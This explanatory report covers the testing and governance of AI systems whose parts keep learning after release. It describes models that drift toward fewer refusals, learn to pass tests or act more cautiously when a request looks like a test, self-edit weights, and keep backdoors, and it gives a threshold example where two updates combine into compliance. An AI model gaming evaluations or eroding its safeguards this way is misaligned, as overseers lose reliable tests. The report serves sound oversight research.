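# Evaluating and governing AI systems whose parts learn separately after release

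## Systems whose parts learn separately, and why one test before release is not enough

Developers and public institutes test an AI system before release to find out what it can do and what it tends to do. This practice developed around large language models, programs that generate text and store what they have learned in weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Those weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so the test results still describe the system people use. But some systems keep learning after release, and in some of these the parts learn on different schedules. A test of the whole system then describes a combination of parts that may last a month or only a minute.

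### Three ways to build such a system

A module is a part of an AI system that has its own version and can change while the other parts stay the same. Examples include a store of remembered conversations, a search index and a safety filter. A learning region is a module made of neural-network weights that learning changes on their own schedule. Continual learning is learning from experience that continues after release and produces lasting changes. The system version is the exact set of module versions, memory contents and settings running at one moment. A test before release examines one system version.

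Research on continual learning goes back decades and has mostly focused on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills because training on new material overwrites the weights that held them. Developers limit it by mixing old training data with the new, or by keeping the main weights fixed and training a small set of added weights.

That small addition is an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights to a frozen base model. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports that Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform tune its Gemini models this way. The base model and each customer's adapter then have separate versions. Some systems hold many adapters, or many larger "expert" networks, and a router decides which of them handle a given input. An adapter is a case of continual learning only if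 something keeps retraining it on what happens in use, rather than a customer training it once and leaving it alone.

Other systems consist of whole components that different teams retrain at different times, with memories around them. In the position paper *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) predict that the field will move this way. They expect developers to recombine and adapt many specialised models, and argue that such an ensemble can change far more often than one large model can be retrained. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) provides a small working example of a system with memories. It gives each language-model agent two stores of past prompts and responses. The medium-term store has a fixed size and is updated frequently, while the long-term store keeps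 the subset that proved frequent or significant. No model weights change, but on a benchmark of 310 prompts the system found a match in its stores 47.7% of the time, so stored content contributed to the result for nearly half the prompts.

The parts can also be groups of weights inside a single network, with some groups changing every few hundred words and others changing rarely. The clearest example is Hope, an experimental design from Google Research.

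### How Hope orders its memory by speed

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. A Transformer has two speeds. Its attention layers respond afresh to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text at hand. Its feed-forward blocks, which store the knowledge from training, do not change once training ends. The Google team set out to add speeds between these two.

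They replace the feed-forward block with a chain of several blocks, B₁ to Bₖ, so that for an input x the output is

y = Bₖ( … B₂( B₁(x) ) … )

Each block has an update frequency, and the frequency fixes its chunk size, the number of tokens that pass between one change to the block and the next. While a chunk goes through, the block's weights stay put and the error signals accumulate. At the end of the chunk the weights move once:

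new weights = old weights − the sum, over the chunk, of (learning rate × error signal)

Blocks with a higher frequency have shorter chunks. They pick up new material quickly and soon lose it, while the slower blocks retain material for longer. The ordinary Transformer is the special case with one block and a frequency of zero.

Google has released no official code or weights, according to *HOPE*, the page for an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million parameters. The reproduction uses a chunk length of 512, and its fast, middle and slow blocks change after every one, two and four chunks respectively. Because the fast block changes after every chunk, the network goes through four new system versions in four chunks, the length of a short document.

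Another learning component, a reworked version of Titans, sits in front of the chain. Titans is an earlier Google design for long-term memory that gives priority to surprising inputs (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). Hope's version generates its own training targets and sets its own learning rate as text comes in. This learning rule is more complex than the chain's, but the component has much less capacity. Behrouz and colleagues expect the whole system to forget more slowly, because material that an update erases from one block may survive in another and return through the starting values that training sets for all the blocks together. However, they attribute forgetting to limited capacity and write that it "is not 'solved' in general".

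The tests were small by the standards of commercial models. The team trained Hope from scratch at about 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, and at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The larger version averaged 58.04 on a set of language and common-sense benchmarks, against 53.38 for a Transformer of the same size and 56.82 for Titans. It did much worse than the Transformer at picking one item out of many similar ones in a long text, scoring 14.8 against 61.4 at 16,000 tokens.

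For the continual-learning experiments, the team took existing Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, set their feed-forward blocks to update on different schedules and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. On three text-classification datasets where new categories arrive over time, the adapted models beat both the same Llama models working from context alone and two established continual-learning methods. In another experiment, a model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang one after the other and then translate from both. The ordinary model scored far lower than when it learned each language alone, but the Hope variant with three extra memory levels nearly recovered the single-language scores. These experiments measure skill, and none checks whether refusals or other behaviours from safety training survive the updates. They are direct evidence that a network with several learning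 speeds can work, but they don't show whether it stays safe.

### Levels of continual learning, and what is in use

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where adaptation takes place. With in-context learning, information builds up over the turns of one session, affects later answers, and is lost when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. Examples include chatbot memory, document retrieval, and the instruction files ("skills") that agents keep. Parameter-based learning changes the weights or the agent's structure in response to experience after release. One system can combine all three.

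Hope does not fit neatly into Pacchiardi and colleagues' categories. They class Nested Learning as parameter-based learning, whose changes persist across sessions. But in one variant of Hope's memory chain, each faster block resets to its starting values at the end of its context and loses what it learned. An overseer therefore has to check whether weight changes made during a session persist after it.

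Definitions of continual learning also differ on whether to include memory and retrieval. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), excludes them because the model only looks things up. He argues that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference matters for repair, but a definition that includes memory and retrieval seems better for judging whether a test result still holds, since a stored note can change later answers just as a changed weight can.

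In-context and storage-based learning are widely used in chatbots and agents. Parameter-based learning in general-purpose models appears to be at the research stage in late 2026. Barez judged in January that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable ones available, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after release as an area of active research. The news since August has also been experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a paper of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors at US universities, who gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and a workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session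 started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and no replication was known. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

Specialised products are a separate case. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) describes a new continual-learning feature from MVTec Software for adapting factory machine-vision software to changing production conditions. It is hard to tell from public announcements how many other specialised products learn in their weights.

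### Why a test result expires

A test result from before release applies to later use only if the system stays the same over time and is the same for every user. Pacchiardi and colleagues formalize this. Let z stand for everything inside the system that experience can alter: the conversation so far, stored memories, weights, and settings. The answer to an input x is then a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z keeps the value it had at release, so the distribution depends only on x, and a tester who samples it well learns something about every later conversation with every customer. Once experience alters z, the same question can get a different answer next week, and another from a different customer's copy, because each copy has its own history.

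Barez considers a government institute that tests a model and writes a report before the developer releases it. The report is useful because the released model is the one the institute tested. If the model then learns from its users, they will be using altered versions that nobody at the institute has seen. Barez therefore gives the report a "half-life" and illustrates how it goes out of date with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. CodeBot learns about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It refuses less, because users who push back on a refusal usually have a good reason and the learning process rewards it for satisfying users. It may also come to behave more cautiously when a request looks like a test. None of these changes involves an attack on the system. Barez adds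 that the effects of safety training have no protected place in the network, so learning meant to improve the assistant's code can erode them.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the evidence that real systems would drift like this comes mostly from related settings. Stephanie Chan gives the example of ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset, in the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (CoLLAS 2025, given again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026). Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model more inclined to mention goblins. They also note that current models' guardrails already erode within single long conversations. They call the same failures "similarly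 plausible" for storage-based and parameter-based learning after release, and the evidence supports little more than that.

Retesting after every change would solve this problem, but Chan thinks current safety evaluations cost too much to run continually. How far testing falls behind depends, according to Chan, on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one scenario from the talk, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

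Chan and Barez both warn of a problem besides cost, which is that a system that learns from everything it encounters will also learn from the tests and may become good at passing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending learning during the test, which avoids this problem but doesn't reduce the cost. They conclude that testing after each step is infeasible for general-purpose systems, and recommend that evaluators study how a system changes as it learns as well as its state on one day.

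### The case that nothing much is new

An experienced release manager might think this concern is exaggerated, because software companies already change their AI systems constantly. They collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and ship it, and everyone accepts that the old test results no longer apply. Barez grants this point and concedes that outsiders know little about how often the models behind today's products change. If a learning system is just a system with more releases, the solution is to do more of the usual testing.

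Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that developers can run a comprehensive test after every learning step when the task is narrow and well defined. A factory inspection system may well qualify. For a general-purpose system, a developer could also hold back what the system has learned, test it, and then include it in an ordinary release. But continual learning would then differ little from present practice, and it would lose speed and personal fit, which are much of the reason for wanting it.

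The comparison weakens as change becomes frequent, automatic and specific to each user. If a model updates every minute, testers can't finish a test before the next version arrives, as they can with an ordinary release. Automatic learning also removes the decision to release, which is the natural point to ask for new test results and hold someone responsible for them. Barez asks whether a model counts as a new version after a million interactions, or after ten million, and there is no obvious answer. When a system learns separately for each user, testers no longer have a single version to examine. A thousand users may have a thousand versions, each with a history that its user may consider private.

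In an ordinary release, the developer tests the new combination of parts as a whole. When the parts update on separate schedules, such as an adapter nightly, a memory hourly and the base model twice a year, nobody has tested most of the combinations in use. Testing each part separately is not enough, because a change in one part can alter what another part does.

Chan's reason for optimism is that much of the problem would go away if researchers solved continual learning in a way that kept core values stable while peripheral knowledge changed. Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of belief as a web, in which experience readily changes the edges but hardly changes the centre. Some studies suggest that networks already learn a little like this, with later training forming a shallow wrapper around older circuits. Chan leaves open whether the centre would hold the right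 things.

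## Listing the parts, how each one changes and who may approve a change

Until researchers can guarantee a stable core, an overseer needs an inventory showing which parts of a learning system can change. Software companies already keep a list of the components in ordinary programs, called a software bill of materials. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the company can check the list to see whether its product uses that component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published voluntary guidelines that extend the idea to AI.

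The guidelines include entries for the version and latest update time of the system and each of its models, a description of the data that flows between components, and a hash of each model. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. The guidelines allow a note that a model learns continually, but they have no entry for what triggers an update, how often updates happen, what a memory contains or who may approve a change. The group considered an entry for how autonomously a system acts but decided against it.

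Some researchers want to record more. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) adds an agent's permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the standing instructions in the prompt and a hash of the initial memory, though only as a concept, with no working tool. That hash goes out of date after the first session.

The inventory should record what each module stores, what triggers its learning, which data it learns from, how often it changes, who shares it, which parts read its output and whether the operator can restore an earlier version. The trigger and the data show who can influence a module. For example, a module that learns from customers' messages can also learn from an attacker's. Testers can use the list of parts that read a module's output to decide what else to retest after a change.

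The inventory should record whether each part can be restored to an earlier state and which effects would survive the restore. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that logs every write and takes snapshots of the whole memory, so an operator can return to an earlier state without replaying the log. The agent must then behave as if it had never seen what came later. Actions outside the system are harder to reverse. *Planarian* (2026) handles them by recording, for each change to a remote service, an action that would undo it. Some changes can't be undone this way, so their effects would remain after a restore.

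### An invented support assistant

Later sections return to this invented example. An online shop for household appliances runs a customer-support assistant that has a fixed base model and five changeable parts.

When a customer's message arrives, the assistant adds its notes about that customer to the prompt. The router reads the message and the notes, then sets how strongly each of two adapters acts on the base model. One adapter holds product knowledge, and the other handles tool use, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model drafts a reply or a tool call. The refusal module reads the prompt and the draft, then lets the draft through, blocks it or passes the case to staff.

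| Part | What it stores | What it learns from | When it changes | Who shares it | Can the shop restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User memory | Up to 50 short text notes | The transcript, at the end of each session | Every session | One customer | Yes, from a log of writes |
| Product-knowledge adapter | Weights for product facts and shop policies | Product pages, and staff answers to cases the assistant passed on | Weekly, on a schedule | All customers | Yes, from saved weights |
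| Tool-use adapter | Weights for choosing and making tool calls | Completed tool calls and the conversations around them | Monthly, on a schedule | All customers | The weights, but not refunds already paid |
| Router | Settings for the strength of each adapter | Records of which settings resolved a case | Monthly, on a schedule | All customers | Yes, from saved settings |
| Refusal module | Weights of a small classifier | Drafts that staff have labelled | Quarterly, on a schedule | All customers | Yes, from saved weights |

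The dependency table needs to show which parts depend on one another while the assistant answers, and which parts later train on other parts' output.

| Part | Parts that use its output while answering | Parts that later train on its output |
|---|---|---|
| User memory | Router, both adapters, refusal module | Tool-use adapter, router, refusal module |
| Product-knowledge adapter | Tool-use adapter when both are on, refusal module | User memory, tool-use adapter, router, refusal module |
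| Tool-use adapter | Product-knowledge adapter when both are on, refusal module | User memory, router, refusal module |
| Router | Both adapters | Tool-use adapter, which sees only the conversations the router sends it |
| Refusal module | None | All four other parts |

Over a few months, the refusal module affects every other part of the assistant, even though a diagram of how the assistant answers a message would put it last, where it affects none of them. For example, if a new version blocks legitimate refunds, the tool-use adapter's next training set will contain fewer completed refunds.

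### What a system version has to include

Suppose the assistant refunds a dishwasher four months after the sale, although the shop accepts returns only within 30 days. An engineer loads the same base model, adapters and refusal module, sends the same message, and gets a correct refusal. The engineer can't reproduce the failure because the test leaves out the customer's memory and the router's settings. The memory held the note "late returns are fine", which the assistant wrote after staff made a single exception for a damaged delivery. With that note in its input, the router turned the product-knowledge adapter, which holds the returns policy, almost off.

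*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that help to improve themselves or the process that improves them. One risk it describes is that a system summarises a successful strategy but leaves out the conditions that made it safe. It also cites a benchmark, EAL-Bench, that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions.

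Saving the memory files may still not be enough. *Memorix* (2026) points out that the same files can produce a different prompt under a different harness, the software around a model that assembles its prompt, and the original prompt then can't be replayed. The shop should therefore save the assembled prompt, the harness version, the router's settings for that message and the random seed used to pick words. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes systems that go further and derive their whole state from a log that only grows. One of them, ActiveGraph, supports exact replay and logs each decision to keep or discard a self-improvement.

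By this definition, the shop has about 10,000 system versions at any moment, because each of its 10,000 returning customers has their own memory. New versions also appear when its four shared parts change, which happens about 20 times a quarter (13 weekly updates to one part, three updates each to the tool-use adapter and the router, and one to the refusal module).

One option is to require fresh approval for every change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses tying an agent's credentials to hashes of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels the credentials. The support assistant would then lose its permission to pay refunds after every conversation. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out that exact hash matching catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. They propose listing, for each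 permission, the kinds of change that leave it valid. Hashes would then identify which version was running, and the kind of change would determine whether another review is needed.

### Sorting updates into classes

Gong and colleagues want safeguards to grow with an update's scope, its persistence and its potential to spread. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds whether there is a limit on how far updates can take the system from the tested version, and whether people can read what changed. The classes below are one way to sort the support assistant's updates by these five properties.

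| Class | Parts | Scope | Persistence | Spread | Size limit | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | User memory | Replies to one customer | Until someone deletes the note | One customer | 50 notes | Readable text |
| Content | Product-knowledge adapter | Facts in replies | Weeks or longer | All customers | Maximum distance from the reference version | Opaque weights |
| Control | Tool-use adapter, router | Actions, and which adapters are on | Months | All customers and other parts | Maximum distance, plus a fixed range for router settings | Opaque weights, though router settings are partly readable |
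| Safeguard | Refusal module | What reaches the customer | A quarter or longer | All customers, and every part's training data | The smallest maximum distance | Opaque weights |

It is hard to state exactly how long an adapter update's effects last. Each retraining starts from the previous version, so unwanted behavior can remain after the version that introduced it has been replaced. The router belongs in the control class, even though its file is tiny and it generates none of the reply, because it can switch off the adapter trained on the rules.

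An update's class depends on what the update does, though the part it came from gives a first indication. If staff copy a common customer note into the instructions for every conversation, the note becomes a control update even though its words haven't changed. Zhang and Zhang make a similar point about permissions, where their test is whether the changed component can influence a protected action. Each class should have its own pass marks, with the strictest for control and safeguard updates.

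### Size limits, and text against weights

A bounded update process has a limit on how far it can take a system from the version that evaluators tested. An unbounded one can drift any distance. Capping each update separately does not achieve this. Let Δₙ be the weights of the product-knowledge adapter after n weekly updates and Δ₀ its weights in the reference version. If no single update moves the weights by more than c, then

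distance from Δ₀ to Δₙ ≤ n × c

After a year the adapter could be 52 times as far from the reference version as any one update may go. The shop should measure from the reference version instead, and require

distance from Δ₀ to Δₙ ≤ c

Even that limit covers only the weights, and a small change in the right place can turn a refusal into a reply. The shop should therefore also limit how many answers to a fixed set of questions may differ from the reference version's. User memory has a cap of 50 notes, but a single note can change what the assistant does, as the dishwasher refund showed. The advantage of user memory is that the shop can clear it and return to an assistant without that customer's history.

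The essay favors storing what a system learns after release as text rather than in weights. People and monitoring programs can read a text memory and notice worrying changes. A filter can check what the system kept, as well as what it saw. An operator can also delete the memory, which is the advantage Barez pointed out. Weights usually allow none of this, although legibility is a matter of degree and researchers can interpret some weight changes.

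An agent whose acquired personality sits in a few text files could spread by copying them, without stealing the model's weights. The essay concedes this but considers opaque memories shared between many copies the greater danger. Text may also not be enough for the hardest work. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, argues that language models handle large amounts of new, interconnected material badly when it exists only in the prompt, so inventing whole fields would require changes to the weights. He doubts that language models can invent whole fields at all. If systems with unbounded weight updates prove much more capable, competition may push companies to release them anyway.

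Both sides rely mostly on argument, and neither has a direct comparison of two otherwise identical systems. I also see a practical limit to the case for text. Readable notes help only if someone reads them, and no one will read 10,000 customers' files every day.

 Monitoring software can read them all, but it will miss things.

A support assistant's knowledge is probably better kept as text than trained into an adapter, because returns policies change, staff need to check them, and applying them requires no new science. The shop could keep its policies in a document that the assistant searches, and train the product-knowledge adapter only for tasks where it measurably does better.

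### Who may change each part

A modification boundary sets out which components a system may change and who can authorise the changes. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not edit its security tests or expand its own permissions. They want the power to approve a lasting update kept separate from the power to propose one.

The support assistant's user memory changes without a person's approval, under fixed rules that forbid notes granting permissions. The support team proposes product-knowledge updates, and a release manager approves them. Engineers propose changes to the tool-use adapter and router, and a risk team that took no part in the training approves them. Someone outside both teams must approve changes to the refusal module. No learning process can write to the test questions, training scripts, logs, approval rules or rollback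 mechanism. The inventory should also list these as fixed parts, so that any change to them is visible.

An update should not be able to change the part used to evaluate it, because the test result may then no longer show whether the update helped. Suppose the shop judges a new tool-use adapter by how many of its refunds the refusal module blocks. If the same update also loosens the refusal module, the number falls whether or not the adapter has improved. The shop should test the new adapter with the old refusal module, and test the new refusal module separately on cases that neither part trained on. An update procedure needs even more protection, because a bad skill affects the tasks that use it, while a weakened approval step can let through many bad updates. Gong and colleagues therefore want changes to the procedure to stay under an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.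 They also warn that a second evaluator adds little independence if it misses the same problems as the first.

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed lasting changes to its own behaviour, and a separate program replayed past cases to decide whether to keep them. Of 383 rejections decided by replay, 211 (55%) involved changes that improved the failure they were meant to fix but damaged behaviour the program was protecting. A rule based only on the original failure would have kept all 211. Each round checked at most two protected cases, so the number of conflicts could be higher. The result supports testing for side effects, but it doesn't show how much a separate approver helps, since an agent that honestly ran the same checks might have rejected the same changes.

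Zhang and Zhang offer a more formal reason for an outside boundary. When a user grants an agent permission, the user also sets a ceiling, B, on the effects it may have. Whatever the agent later proposes, a monitor outside its control allows only the part that falls under the ceiling:

permission in force = permission proposed ∩ B

If the ceiling is a £50 refund, a good record might raise the assistant's working limit from £20 to £50, but only a person can raise it to £60. Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent cannot push its effects past the ceilings that users set. The proof requires that the monitor checks every protected action, judges its possible effects correctly and cannot be altered by the agent. An update that can rewrite the monitor violates the last condition, so they want the system to block such changes by default and send them through an external route. The proof does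 not cover whether a £40 refund was right, and they have not measured how often permissions go stale in practice.

*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent built with some of these boundaries. The agent may rewrite its own code and prompts, but several models review each change, and its written constitution gives the operator final authority over shutdown, rollback and replacement. A broader review of the whole codebase runs only under one of the owner's settings. Zhang and Zhang's proof depends on a control that the agent cannot reach, which is stronger than a constitution that the agent reads.

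Gong and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so the support for their claims varies. The studies they cite have tested several of the dangers, showing that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour, that planted backdoors can survive later safety training, and that a model can pass on traits through generated data that never mentions them. Most of these results come from controlled settings, and Gong and colleagues caution that such failures do not necessarily show that risk builds up over repeated self-improvement. Their modification boundaries, separate approval and scaled safeguards are proposals. They expect how well these controls work to depend on the threat and on whether the operator can enforce the boundaries.

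## How a change in one part alters the behaviour of the others

The risk team that approves a new tool-use adapter controls its contents, but it also needs to know how the new version affects the rest of the support assistant. Some designers of modular systems expect no effect. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot whose skills are separately trained modules. They argue that because each module has its own parameters, "updating one capability does not affect others".

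Retraining the tool-use adapter leaves every number stored in the product-knowledge adapter unchanged, but the product-knowledge adapter's effect may still change. That effect depends on the text it receives, how strongly the router applies the adapter, and what later parts do with the result.

Engineers knew about this problem before today's language models existed. In a 2015 paper on the difficulty of maintaining machine learning systems, Sculley and colleagues called it entanglement. They also warned about undeclared consumers, programs that use a component's output without its owner's knowledge. Both make it hard to tell what else retraining one component will affect.

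### What two separate tests leave out

Let f(a, b) be a score for some behaviour of the whole system, such as how strongly it leans towards refusing a harmful request. Here a and b are the weights of two learning regions. One update changes a by Δa and another changes b by Δb. For small changes and a smooth score, a second-order expansion gives

f(a + Δa, b + Δb) ≈ f(a, b) + g_aᵀΔa + ½ Δaᵀ H_aa Δa + g_bᵀΔb + ½ Δbᵀ H_bb Δb + Δaᵀ H_ab Δb

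The g terms are slopes and the H terms are blocks of second derivatives. A test of the first update alone picks up the two terms that contain only Δa, and a test of the second update alone picks up the two that contain only Δb. The last term appears in neither test. It is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the sum of the separate effects does not explain:

f(a + Δa, b + Δb) − f(a + Δa, b) − f(a, b + Δb) + f(a, b) ≈ Δaᵀ H_ab Δb

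Each entry of H_ab measures how much the effect of changing one weight in the first region depends on one weight in the second. These entries can be large even when the regions share no weights. For example, in a network where a single weight a feeds a single weight b, an input x produces the output b × a × x. The second derivative of the output with respect to a and b is x, which is zero only when the input is zero.

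For the same reason, two updates can interact even when they are at right angles. Researchers often compare updates by their cosine similarity, which is zero in that case. It is always zero for updates to separate regions, because no weight appears in both. But the interaction also depends on H_ab, which can link weights changed by one update to weights changed by the other.

The interaction also grows with the product of the two changes. If each region takes ten equal steps in the same direction and H_ab stays roughly constant, the interaction between the total changes is about 100 times the interaction between a single step in each region. An approver who tests each small update only against the previous version could find a negligible interaction every time.

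A change in one part can cause problems when refusals depend on a threshold. Suppose a system refuses a request when a detector's score multiplied by a router's weight exceeds 0.5.

| Detector score | Router weight | Product | Does the system refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | No |

One team retrains the detector and tests it with the old router, while another team retrains the router and tests it with the old detector. The system refuses a harmful request in both tests, so both updates pass. When the two updates are combined, the system complies with that request.

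The interaction in the product is small and positive. Adding the separate losses of 0.3 and 0.4 predicts a product of 0.30, but the true figure is 0.42, so the interaction is +0.12. The refusal fails because the two losses together cross the threshold. Neither update alone changes whether the system refuses, but together they have the largest possible effect on it.

The expansion also fails here if someone applies it to the yes-or-no result. That result is constant away from the threshold, so every derivative is zero and the expansion predicts no interaction. The teams would have learned more from the product itself, since the detector update cut its margin above 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.2 and the router update cut it to 0.1. The section on testing combinations covers how to measure interactions in a real system, where nobody knows the formula.

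### A part receives inputs it was not trained on

The support assistant's refusal module learned from drafts that the old adapters produced. When a new product-knowledge adapter phrases its answers differently, the refusal module has to judge text unlike its training examples. Its error rate may change even though its own weights and code have not.

Qin and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when testing their own system on simulated robot tasks. On one task, four separately trained policies took turns controlling the robot, and a step counter set when to switch. Each policy could therefore take over in a situation that another had left. The team compared this with a single policy that had the same total training budget. In episodes that reached the goal position, the single policy still held it at the end 73.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the four rotating policies.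 The ranges across four training runs of each did not overlap.

Splitting the budget between four policies might explain some of that gap, but the handover was at least part of the cause. When the team restored a termination condition, which ends a policy's turn according to the state of the task instead of the clock, the robot held the goal more often in every run. Qin and colleagues report that their experiment refutes the idea that evolving a set of modules beats changing one policy. The experiment shows that parts with separate parameters can work badly together, but it doesn't measure how updating one module affects the other three.

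A change to the base model can have the same effect on an adapter that nobody has touched. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (*Audit Before You Merge*, 2026) combined public LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. In a controlled comparison, adding the weight changes from a set that included this adapter lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 21.7 points. Without this and the other defective adapters, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and the team traced essentially all of the difference to the adapter trained on the wrong base.

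Such mismatches appear to be common. Only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 public adapters passed the team's two checks, which test whether the adapter's declared base exactly matches the model in use and whether its weight changes are large enough to matter. On a second model family, Mistral, two of four candidate adapters came from an earlier minor version of the base, and a check on size alone would have accepted both. A company with one release process should do better, because these adapters came from a public hub where nobody manages the set as a whole. The shop would still face the problem when it replaced its base model, because both its adapters would have been made for the old one.

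### The router sends work elsewhere

In the dishwasher refund, one customer's note led the router to turn the product-knowledge adapter down almost to zero. In larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 4, a router makes a similar selection for every token. The design replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller "expert" blocks, and the router picks a few of them each time.

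The safety of these models depends heavily on the router. Earlier researchers found that harmful requests to a safety-trained model consistently activate particular experts, and that switching those experts off makes the model much less safe even though no weight has changed. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, asked whether fine-tuning has the same effect by accident. For a harmful request x, they define the drift in routing as

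drift(x) = D_KL( routing of x in the original model ‖ routing of x in the fine-tuned model )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they separate.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three open models on about 5,500 harmless instructions and, separately, on 5,000 ordinary dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Routing of harmful requests drifted in both cases, and the share of unsafe replies rose with the drift. The harmful mixture had a much larger effect. In OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, it raised the share of unsafe replies from 0% to 62%.

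Longer training could cause both the routing drift and the unsafe replies. To test whether routing was responsible, Kim and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for drift, calculated on 100 harmful instructions. Unsafe replies fell from 62% to 5%, while the summarisation score fell only from 49.3 to 48.9. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the penalty cut unsafe replies from 58% to 2%. It worked less well when the harmless part of the data trained OLMoE to write database queries, cutting unsafe replies from 64% to 17%.

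This is good evidence that routing matters to refusal, and it covers eight models of up to 141 billion parameters. It doesn't quite prove that routing alone caused the failures, because the penalty adjusts the model's weights and may also preserve safe behaviour in other ways. The experiments also fine-tuned each model as a whole, rather than updating the experts and the router on separate schedules. But the router chooses experts using an internal representation that earlier layers compute, so an update to those layers could send a harmful request to different experts without changing the router.

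*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proposes a defence that trains the safety-critical experts to refuse and also trains the router to handle disguised harmful requests more like the plain ones the model already refuses. Either change alone could fail in the way the detector and router did in the example above. An operator can also check for drift by comparing the routes of a fixed set of harmful requests with their routes in the reference version, the fixed and fully tested version that serves as the standard for later ones. Kim and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers of OLMoE, so those are the layers to monitor if recording every route is impractical.

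### Adapters and merged weights conflict

Merging combines several fine-tuned models, or several adapters, by adding their weight changes to a shared base:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Each λ sets the strength of one change. Merging is popular because it needs no further training, but this also means that nobody has trained the combination to behave well.

Early safety research on model merging studied merges that included a misaligned model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular methods and found that they carried over misalignment along with expertise. They proposed generating safety examples and using them, together with examples from each specialist field, to decide how to combine the models. Later studies have measured what happens when every model is acceptable on its own.

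Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, trained four adapters for Llama-3-8B, one each for language understanding, maths, code and safety. They compared ordinary LoRA adapters with dense and sparse versions of their own design, which uses fixed random projections to put the adapters' changes nearly at right angles to one another. The sparse version trains a tenth as many weights as the dense one, or about 5% as many as ordinary LoRA. The table gives results before and after merging the adapters by weighted sum. Refusal is the share of harmful requests refused, and code is the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts.

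| Adapters | Refusal, safety adapter alone | Refusal, all four merged | Code, code adapter alone | Code, all four merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.6% | 84.4% | 50.8% | 22.3% |
| LoRI, dense | 92.8% | 86.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| LoRI, sparse | 93.8% | 84.7% | 59.6% | 54.0% |

Near-orthogonal adapters almost eliminated the loss in code but did much less for refusal, which fell by 6.2 points with the dense design and 7.2 with ordinary LoRA. The other four ways of merging the ordinary adapters left refusal between 74% and 79%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging in a safety adapter may not be enough where a system needs strong safety guarantees. Some of the loss in refusal may occur because a weighted sum can apply the safety adapter at less than full strength.

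Aharon and colleagues measured skills, not refusals, using four adapters that had passed their quality checks. Adding all the adapters' changes at full strength lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Halving the strength of every adapter brought the maths score back to within 0.2 points of the base model's, but left the programming score 6.7 points below the base model's.

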